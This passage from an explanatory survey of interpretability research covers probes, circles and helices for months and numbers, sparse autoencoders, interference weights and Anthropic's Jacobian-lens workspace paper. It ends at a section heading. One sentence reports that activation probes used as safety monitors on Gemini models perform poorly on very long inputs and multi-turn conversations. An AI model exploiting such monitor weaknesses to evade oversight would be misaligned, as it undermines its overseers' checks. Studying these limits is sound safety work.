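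A probe that works on new kinds of input is more likely to be reading the property itself than something that happened to accompany it in the training data. *H-Probes* (2026) trained probes to recover tree structures from language models' activations during reasoning. The probes learned from trees one or two levels deep and also worked on trees three or four levels deep and on more natural problems. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes for whether a sentence is grammatical carry over from one grammatical phenomenon to another. Accuracy was still higher when training and testing covered the same phenomenon, by an average of 14 per cent at the critical point in the sentence and 7 per cent at its end.

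Other probes did much worse. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that rate the proficiency of people writing in a foreign language. Their average agreement with the true ratings was 0.587 on texts like those they were trained on, but 0.379 on texts from other sources, 0.043 better than a simple baseline. The probes had apparently learned to rely on a text's language and topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models do poorly on very long inputs and multi-turn conversations, which matters if they are used as safety monitors.

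These results suggest that it matters whether the training examples separate the property from features that usually occur with it. If the strongest writers in a collection all write about politics, a probe for writing quality can score well by detecting politics. Even if a probe generalises, that isn't evidence that the network uses the property, since a network could contain a general representation of grammaticality that has no effect on its output.

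### What a probe and an intervention establish together

Two results together are enough to conclude that a network encodes a property at a given layer, and that its output depends on that encoding for inputs like those tested. The first is that a probe on that layer reads the property accurately on new inputs, and does clearly better than the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input. The second is that editing the activations along the probe's direction changes the output as a change in the property should.

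The second condition requires a specific prediction, because almost any large disturbance will change a network's output. Othello-GPT, for example, had to produce the legal moves for a particular altered board. It also helps to compare the edit with similar ones. Gurnee and Tegmark held nine other neurons at fixed values to see whether the time neuron's effect was unusual. When features lie along overlapping directions, editing one also slightly changes the others.

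Even when an edit succeeds, the network may have another way to reach the answer, as Othello-GPT's late games illustrate. A successful edit also doesn't reveal the steps between the property and the output. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then works out the legal moves, but researchers had to examine individual neurons and attention heads to learn how it does this. Highly flexible probes require extra caution because a flexible enough translation can make almost any algorithm appear to match almost any network.

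A failed edit does not prove that the network ignores the information, because other layers may still hold the original or may undo the change. Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few of Othello-GPT's layers had little effect on its moves, although the network clearly uses its representation of the board.

Othello also makes the test unusually exact, because its rules determine every legal move on every board. Most sentences have no fixed set of correct next words, so interventions on language models usually show only that a prediction changed in the expected direction.

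## Whether exact mathematical structure survives in models trained on ordinary text

Some questions in ordinary language have exactly one right answer. Four months after November is always March, and 37 + 25 is 62. Researchers have used such questions to look for exact structure in models trained on general text, rather than on a single task like the small network that adds on dials. They have found circles, helices and other regular shapes, but a model doesn't always compute with the shape that seems suited to the calculation.

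### Concepts as directions

Much of this research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims: every feature lies along a single line, and the model's state is a sum of the few features that are active on the current input. In symbols, the residual stream vector for a text t is

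x(t) = f₁(t)v₁ + f₂(t)v₂ + f₃(t)v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ(t) is the feature's strength, which is zero for most features on most texts. For the word "bonjour", the strength might be 3 for "French" and 2 for "greeting". The hypothesis allows for superposition, so the directions only need to be nearly at right angles, meaning that |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≤ δ for some small number δ.

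A feature of this kind can only get stronger or weaker. That works for "this text is French", but not for the day of the week, because a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends even though they are consecutive days. Engels and colleagues therefore let fᵢ(t) be a short list of numbers instead of a single number, and replace the direction vᵢ with a matrix that maps the list into the stream.

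Any two ordinary features could be paired and called a two-dimensional feature, so the definition also requires that a feature be irreducible. This means it can't be split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. A circle meets this requirement. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.5, its vertical coordinate can only be about 0.87 or −0.87, so the two coordinates aren't independent.

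### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for mathematical structure by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In both models, the days of the week and the months of the year lay in order around circles. Few of the other groups had a shape they could interpret. They don't know whether such shapes are rare or their method missed them.

Researchers tested whether models use the day and month circles by asking questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can have the right structure for a calculation without being able to do it.

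In the two more capable models, the researchers replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day or month, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle of days, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

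They also found that "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the circle represents time continuously, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that it behaves more like seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved a day's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far as clock times did.

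Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed Wednesday's point halfway towards Thursday's. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a separate direction, which distinguishes late from early, changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the point moved towards the centre of the circle along the line from one of the days, rather than into the gap between them.

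There are only seven days of the week, so a continuous quantity such as colour might behave differently. Adding days doesn't require any points between those seven, just as the dials for addition modulo 113 need only 113 positions. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that a model uses all of a smooth curve drawn through a few points.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more elaborate code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a model's vector for a number a is roughly a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

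cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase. With T = 10, climbing ten steps brings you back to the same side of the staircase, so the angle gives the last digit and the height gives the size of the number. The models use four such circles with a shared height. Adding the angles of 37 and 25 gives the angles of 62 on every circle:

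| Period T | Angle of 37 | Angle of 25 | Sum of angles | Angle of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360°, a full turn | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432°, or 72° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

To test whether the models use this code, the researchers gave them a sum with the wrong first number, then overwrote that number's vector with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21. Copying in the model's own vector for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a nine-term polynomial instead of the helix raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers.

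At the end of the problem, where the model must answer, a helix for a + b described the activations well. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by turning dials, like the small network, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. The helix also did worse than a simple statistical summary of the activations on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures. GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of the sums right, so a code based on exact mathematics doesn't guarantee correct answers.

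### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does the addition with the same circular representations it uses for ordinary sums, rather than the more obvious method of moving halfway round a circle of months.

Researchers trained probes to find the parts of the activations that hold the month, the number of months to add, and the answer. The inputs come together in layer 18, but the part where the answer forms has no circle of months until layers 22 to 25. Probes trained on plain sums found circles there with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but none with the period of 12 that a calendar would need.

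The researchers also copied activations between problems. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into a plain sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Questions that led to the same month by different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. The model often had the right sum (for twenty months after October, this is 30) even when it named the wrong month. On the questions where it named the wrong month, the copied activations produced the right sum 63 per cent of the time.

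Only 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, do most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86 per cent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group computes where the answer falls in that period's cycle. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

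These results are compatible with the earlier experiments on circles, although the models differ. Engels and colleagues showed that a model uses the position on the circle to identify the month in the question. A later step could convert the position for August into the number 8, much as a lookup table could read the codes for digits without multiplying them. The months are arranged in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found no sign that the model adds by moving around it.

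The result also bears on the claim that models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules. Each of the 28 neurons follows a narrow rule, but together they carry out one procedure, which the model uses for months, days, hours and plain sums instead of a separate mechanism for each.

### Counting characters

Another curved code appears when a model continues text with lines of a fixed width, a task that people do by eye. The model must predict where each line will end, but it receives tokens, not letters, so it has to work out how much of the line is full.

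*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the total as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Finally, the model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a straight boundary can separate the cases where it should start a new line from those where it shouldn't. The researchers confirmed this account with interventions. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

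In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later found a similar code in Llama 3.1 8B. The model's average activations for each character count follow a helix. Deleting the three directions that contain the helix made the model much worse at placing line breaks, whereas deleting three random directions made little difference.

### Why text produces circles

The circle of months appears even in static word vectors, which involve no calendar arithmetic. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives the circle from how often pairs of words occur together. It starts with a score for each pair of words:

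M(i, j) ≈ log( P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than they would by chance. Training finds vectors whose products, v(i) · v(j), reproduce these scores as closely as possible.

The derivation assumes that the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Each row of the table of scores is then the row above it shifted by one place, which mathematicians call a circulant matrix. Four seasons with invented scores make a small example:

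| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The best vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the table only stretches. Multiplying the table by the list (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (3, 0, −3, 0), which is the same list times 3. The list (0, 1, 0, −1) also comes back times 3. These two lists are the cosines and sines of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the first list supplies each season's horizontal coordinate and the second its vertical one, the seasons are at

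- spring: (1, 0)
- summer: (0, 1)
- autumn: (−1, 0)
- winter: (0, −1)

These points lie in order around a circle. Of the other two eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 9, but it is the same for every season, so it only moves the whole circle. The eigenvector (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 and puts alternate seasons slightly above and below the plane of the circle. Researchers have seen such ripples in real models.

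The same argument works for a cycle of any length n. Number the items k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, let θ = 360°/n, and let c(d) be the score for items d steps apart. Multiplying row k of the table by a cosine wave gives

Σ c(d) cos((k + d)θ) = [Σ c(d) cos(dθ)] × cos(kθ)

where d runs once round the cycle. The sine terms cancel because the score is the same for d steps forwards and d steps back. The part in square brackets doesn't depend on k, so the wave comes back with its shape unchanged. A sine wave comes back multiplied by the same number, which is why the result is a circle and not an ellipse. For months, θ is 30 degrees. Faster waves also work, but the slowest one dominates when scores fall off smoothly with distance.

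The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models. The months still formed a circle after every score between one month and another was deleted, because many other words carry information about the season. Associations such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August are enough to put the months in order.

Other patterns in text lead to other shapes. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so their representations form an open curve. Korchinski and colleagues showed that attributes with two values, such as male or female and royal or common, produce parallelograms. This explains why subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

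### Keeping track of a hidden state

Counts of word pairs can't be the whole explanation, because a good prediction often depends on the order of everything that came before. A simple machine with three hidden states, A, B and C, shows what such a prediction involves. At each step, the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the letter of its state with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

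Someone who sees only the letters can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each state is. The probabilities start out equal, and after an A they are 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, allowing for a possible move first changes them to about 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplying these by the chance of printing B in each state, and rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

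Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on the letters produced by a machine of this kind, with the task of predicting its output. They found that a linear probe on the residual stream recovered the fractal.

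In this example, the probabilities of the next letter follow directly from the state probabilities, so any network that predicts well needs much the same information near its output. It is more surprising that a weighted sum of activations recovers this information so closely. The match fails earlier in the network, where *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a different fractal between the attention and feed-forward parts. Attention adds up a vector for each past letter, giving older letters less weight, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities.

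*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2026) measured how the fractal develops over training. In 16 small transformers, both the error in predicting letters and the error in recovering the state probabilities fell smoothly for 10 million steps, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in training divided the error by a similar factor. In the one run that continued to 100 million steps, the fractal started to become slightly less accurate at about 50 million, then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't carry out Bayes' rule exactly, so it may have been settling on the closest approximation it could compute.

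These networks had about 142,000 parameters and processed ten-letter sequences, which have only 29,524 different beginnings. That is nearly five parameters per beginning, so limited capacity probably didn't force the networks to learn the pattern. Farrugia-Roberts argues that the smooth improvement is a hint against treating networks as lookup tables. But the study varied only training length, not network size, and it doesn't show that the sharper fractal caused the better predictions.

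### Training on the shape alone

In a model trained on ordinary text, the circles and helices are noisier than the formulas suggest. Todd and colleagues tested whether making these shapes more exact would improve the model's answers. They added a small set of trainable weights to Llama 3.1 8B and trained them only to move certain activations towards ideal positions, with no signal about whether the answers were right. In the task about months, the targets were evenly spaced points on the circles used for numbers, and in the task about line breaks, they were points on a helix. They also trained a second version on the same data in the usual way, using the right answers.

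| Version of the model | Month questions answered correctly | Average error in line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 13.5 characters |
| Trained on answers | 71.9% | 4.6 characters |
| Trained on the shape alone | 73.3% | 7.3 characters |
| Original with the tidier positions copied in | about 37% | 12.9 characters |

The third row is good evidence that the shapes matter, since training on a shape unrelated to the answers would be unlikely to double the model's score. The fourth row shows that the shapes aren't enough, because copying the tidier positions into the original model hardly helped. The training must also have changed something else that the model needs. In the case of months, copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

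A model can perform better with a less regular shape. On a scale where 1 is a perfect helix, the original model's representation of the character count scored 0.69. Training on the shape raised the score to 0.93. Training on answers raised it only to 0.73, but the resulting model made smaller errors than the one trained on the shape.

The original model did worst on large numbers of months and on long lines, both of which are uncommon in text. Todd and colleagues suggest that the shapes are most distorted for values that were rare in a model's training data, as one would expect if the shapes come from the statistics of that data.

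### Whether inherited structure counts

Nastase and colleagues, who think language models learn conventions of usage rather than compact rules, could accept the whole derivation of the circle. A model that closely fits how people use the names of months will arrange them in a circle, whether or not it has any rule about the calendar. GPT-2 has the circle but seems to lack such a rule, since it can't do arithmetic with months.

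A fit like this still has structure, in the sense that it can be described compactly, even though the structure comes from the text. A table of scores for twelve months has 144 entries, but the symmetry leaves only seven different values, one for each distance from zero to six months. The circle captures most of the pattern with two coordinates per month.

The statistics of word pairs can explain why August sits on a circle, but they explain the addition less easily. A table of memorised facts about months probably wouldn't produce 14 when someone copies its contents into a plain sum. Here Llama 3.1 8B seems to have learned a procedure that works across subjects, as we would expect if training builds readable algorithms.

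The next step in the calculation is converting the sum to a month, which the model apparently does much less systematically than it adds. The original model answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, where the sum is the number of the month, but quickly got worse as the sums grew. A rule that subtracts 12 until the result is a month would treat 14 and 86 in much the same way. Feucht and colleagues haven't worked out how the model does the conversion.

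## How much of a model's activity learned dictionaries of features explain

Researchers who study how models represent months or numbers choose the concept in advance, so their results don't show how much of a model's other activity is readable. To find out, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's activations into features that nobody specified beforehand. These features make up a learned dictionary. Researchers who use this method assume that models store features in superposition, along directions that overlap slightly.

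### Why so many directions fit

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but many more fit if the angles can be a few degrees off. For example, we can build two vectors by tossing a coin for each of their n entries, writing 1/√n for heads and −1/√n for tails. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product would be 0 if they were perpendicular and 1 if they were identical. It is a sum of n terms that are each 1/n or −1/n. Most of these terms cancel, leaving a sum that is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

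The probability that two random unit vectors in n dimensions overlap by more than δ is at most 2e^(−nδ²/2), which falls exponentially as n grows. N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so if N is below e^(nδ²/4), some set of N vectors has no overlap above δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, this limit is e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions, with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce this arrangement. Their network had to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter list h and then recover it:

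h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network kept only the most important features when many were active at once, but it stored more features than h had dimensions when they were rarely active. When h had two dimensions, the network could arrange five features as a regular pentagon.

Suppose each of those five features is on (1) or off (0). If one is on, the dot products are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Multiplying by 1.45 and subtracting 0.45 turns these into 1, 0 and a negative number, which ReLU sets to 0, so the network recovers the input. But if two features that aren't neighbours are on together, both come out as 0, and the feature between them, which is off, comes out as 0.45. If each feature is on independently 1 per cent of the time, two or more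 are on together for only about one input in 1,000. Superposition therefore works well for rare features, and most things a text might mention are rare.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features from the crowded space. For an activation vector x, it computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds the vector:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

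x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The direction dᵢ has length 1 and belongs to feature i, while eᵢ, b and cᵢ are other numbers that training adjusts. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part measures reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, so most features are zero on any given input. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

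Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of the neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, while the dictionaries contained much more specific features, such as ones for Arabic script or DNA sequences. In larger dictionaries, a feature often split into several narrower ones. Researchers still dispute whether the neurons' mixed responses come from superposition.

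In 2024, Anthropic used the method on Claude, a commercial model. When its researchers amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in all its answers. This showed that features in a dictionary can affect behaviour, but not how much of the model the whole dictionary explains. Bricken and colleagues had also left open whether models are really composed of such features or the features are only a convenient description.

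### What the dictionaries leave out

One way to test a dictionary is to replace a model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. OpenAI researchers did this in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Prediction improves slowly as computing power grows, so the loss in accuracy was smaller than the tenfold gap suggests, but the reconstructions still left out much of what the last 90 per cent of training had added.

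Measures of reconstruction can hide how much a dictionary's errors affect a model's predictions. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a dictionary of 50,000 features on a model with 3 billion parameters. The dictionary accounted for 86.4 per cent of the variation in the activations, but its errors disturbed the model's predictions about three times as much as random errors of the same size. Earlier tests had found ratios between 2 and 4.5. The errors must therefore fall disproportionately along directions that strongly affect the model's predictions.

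Claflin suggests that the remainder contains information about how features combine, for example that "surprise" implies joy with "birthday" but anxiety with "diagnosis". To test this, Claflin added a component that predicted the dictionary's errors from its features, which reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent. However, only 4.5 per cent of the correction came from interactions between features, and the rest came from weighted sums of them. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger dictionary might learn the weighted sums by itself, so most of the improvement isn't evidence of a separate code for combinations.

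The loss function also doesn't determine a unique dictionary. If one dictionary has a feature with strength 3 and another has two copies of it with strengths 1 and 2, the reconstruction and the penalty are the same. The researcher has to choose the dictionary's size in advance, so if a concept doesn't appear, the model may lack it or the dictionary may be too small to include it.

### Readable features in random networks

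Dictionaries have too many features for people to check each one, so researchers often have a language model do it. The model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. It then uses the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages are the ones that activate the feature. A high score on these judgments seems to show that the feature is meaningful.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries for trained models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with dictionaries for copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the dictionaries for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models, even though the random copies couldn't predict text.

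Features learned from a random network can score well because even a random network turns the same word into a similar vector each time. A dictionary can then learn a feature for "Tuesday", and the description "the word Tuesday" will score very well. When the researchers gave each word a fresh random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. They also found that in trained models, but not in random networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract.

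The dictionaries for trained models therefore contain something that training produced, but the usual score doesn't measure it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every dictionary with one learned from a random network, much as good probing experiments compare trained and untrained networks.

### Simple methods and changing priorities

If dictionaries identify the features a model uses, they should be good tools for changing its behaviour. On AxBench, a benchmark that tests this, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. No method that edited the model's internal representations beat asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt, at least on the basic version of the task. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes the result for sparse autoencoders.

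AxBench measures how useful a dictionary is, not how accurately it describes the model. A prompt can make a model talk about bridges without showing how the model represents them, so a dictionary could do worse than prompting and still be accurate. But dictionaries take a lot of computing power to produce. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of them, used more than 20 per cent as much as training GPT-3. A researcher who already knows which concept to look for could train thousands of probes with much less computing power.

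Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. That December, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in a post that the wider plan of reverse-engineering whole models had made too little progress towards its near-term goals, and that researchers should concentrate on practical problems. These were judgements about where to spend effort, and they don't show that the features are illusory. About four years is also a short time to reverse-engineer something as complicated as a language model.

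### Features that tile a curve

Some of the dictionaries' failures may come from treating every feature as a single direction. Days of the week lie around a circle, and the training penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature strengths, can favour a dictionary that breaks the circle up. Suppose the circle has radius 1. A dictionary with four features, pointing right, up, left and down, can reproduce every point on it. With Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51 degrees, which takes 0.62 of "right" and 0.78 of "up", for a penalty of 1.4λ. A dictionary with a separate feature for each day represents Tuesday with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The seven features have a lower penalty, but the list of features doesn't show that the days form a circle.

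Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling. They tested dictionaries on artificial data made from known shapes. With about four features active at a time, a small group of features captured each whole shape. With many more active, redundant features covered the same regions. Dictionaries for real language models mixed the two solutions, dividing some parts of a curve too finely and covering others several times. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adds that a dictionary may use its extra features to tile a common curve more finely instead of capturing rarer features.

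Bhalla and colleagues use these results to defend dictionaries against three common complaints:

- **Different training runs produce different features.** Two dictionaries can divide the same curve at different points and both be valid.
- **Changing one feature often has little effect or breaks the model's output.** The change pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it.
- **Many features are hard to describe.** A feature that covers a short piece of a curve may make sense only together with its neighbours.

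They propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On the artificial data, this method recovered the original shapes without being given them. It answers the first complaint well, but it means giving up the original hope that each dictionary entry would be a separate concept. It also doesn't recover information lost in the reconstruction.

*The features a model thinks in* raises the more basic objection that a model's features may not form one dictionary. A model might, for example, represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits would read the direction for "elephant" to look up facts about elephants, while others would read "size", which the model also uses for houses and economies. The activations can be written as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes,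 but adding both sums would count everything twice. With either dictionary, the circuits that read the other kind of feature look very complicated.

Commenters replied that such a model has no real concept of an elephant, only a typical combination of attributes. But if a circuit uses that combination, leaving it out of the dictionary makes the circuit harder to understand. The example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often real models work this way.

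### Connections that do nothing useful

Even a perfect dictionary of features might not reveal how a model works, because the connections between features overlap too. Suppose one feature writes to the residual stream along direction d and a later one reads along direction r. The strength of their connection, called a virtual weight, is r · d. Since the stream has more features than dimensions, r and d usually overlap a little, so the features are connected even when the connection serves no purpose. A useless or harmful connection is called an interference weight. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider these weights a central obstacle to going from explaining single prompts to explaining the whole model.

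Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found examples of interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. In one case, the model has to predict the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because it adds up several contributions. The direct path from "IN" most favours "Mrs", attention most favours "ely", and the feed-forward layer most favours "ATION", but all three give "E" a fairly high score. Someone who read only the largest weights would learn very little about how the model completes the word.

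The researchers expressed the model as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and estimated how much each weight affects the predictions. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, so the probability of the correct token fell by about 1 per cent on average. Removing 85 per cent raised the loss by 0.07.

About half of a random sample of connection weights improved the model's predictions at least slightly, but an estimated 2.4 per cent of the weights provided 90 per cent of the benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is their choice of features, and that a better set, which they haven't yet found, would have fewer useful connections.

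### Reading the words a model could say

Another approach is to look only for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, for this purpose. It gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction in the residual stream. These directions also form a dictionary, but the entries come with labels, so nobody has to guess what they mean.

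To build the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the stream at one token would change the final layer's vectors, both at that token and at later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ)h))

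The matrix J(ℓ) replaces all the remaining layers. The model's output step then rescales the result (norm), gives each token a score (U) and turns the scores into probabilities (softmax). The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce. On any one prompt, a change might affect the output for reasons specific to that prompt, and averaging across prompts removes most of these effects.

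When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The paper calls this part the J-space. To test whether it has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers, the researchers split each representation of an unspoken intermediate concept, such as the spider, into a part inside the J-space and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected the answer on 61 per cent of questions, while swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent. When the researchers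 stopped the change to the remainder from spreading into the J-space, it redirected the answer on only 6 per cent.

Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions across a wide range of layers cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps, which suggests that writing can partly replace the J-space.

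The paper compares this arrangement to global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for reasoning and report, while most processing stays automatic. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the J-space is an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That objection matters less to the claim that the J-space helps the model reason, because the swaps that tested this claim could have failed.

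The link with verbal report partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The multi-step reasoning results are stronger evidence, but they may have a simpler explanation. If the directions for France and Paris both contain some general "Frenchness", swapping France for China might change the answer without an intermediate step. Anthropic found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports that the core findings also hold in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, although on some prompts in that model the two swaps worked about equally well. According to the review, models do have a working memory of this kind, but the lens probably misses some of its contents and produces false positives.

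The finding that 90 per cent or more of the variation lies outside the J-space doesn't measure exactly how much of the model's processing is automatic. This is partly because the lens has entries only for single tokens, and many concepts need several. The lens also shows little readable content in roughly the first third of the layers, where the model may have no such working memory or the lens may not work.

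People can also read at least some of the automatic processing that a model doesn't put into words. When Claude decides where to break a line of text, no character count appears in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers doesn't move the break. If someone asks how long the line is, the count appears, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. But other researchers had already traced the count that controls line breaks along a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

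## Whether single neurons are readable

Learned dictionaries have to be trained, and their reconstructions leave out part of what the model computes. A model's own neurons have neither drawback, but for years most researchers thought they were too muddled to study one at a time. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mistaken. He had co-written *Zoom In*, the InceptionV1 study that made the muddled neurons famous.

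### Why researchers gave up on neurons

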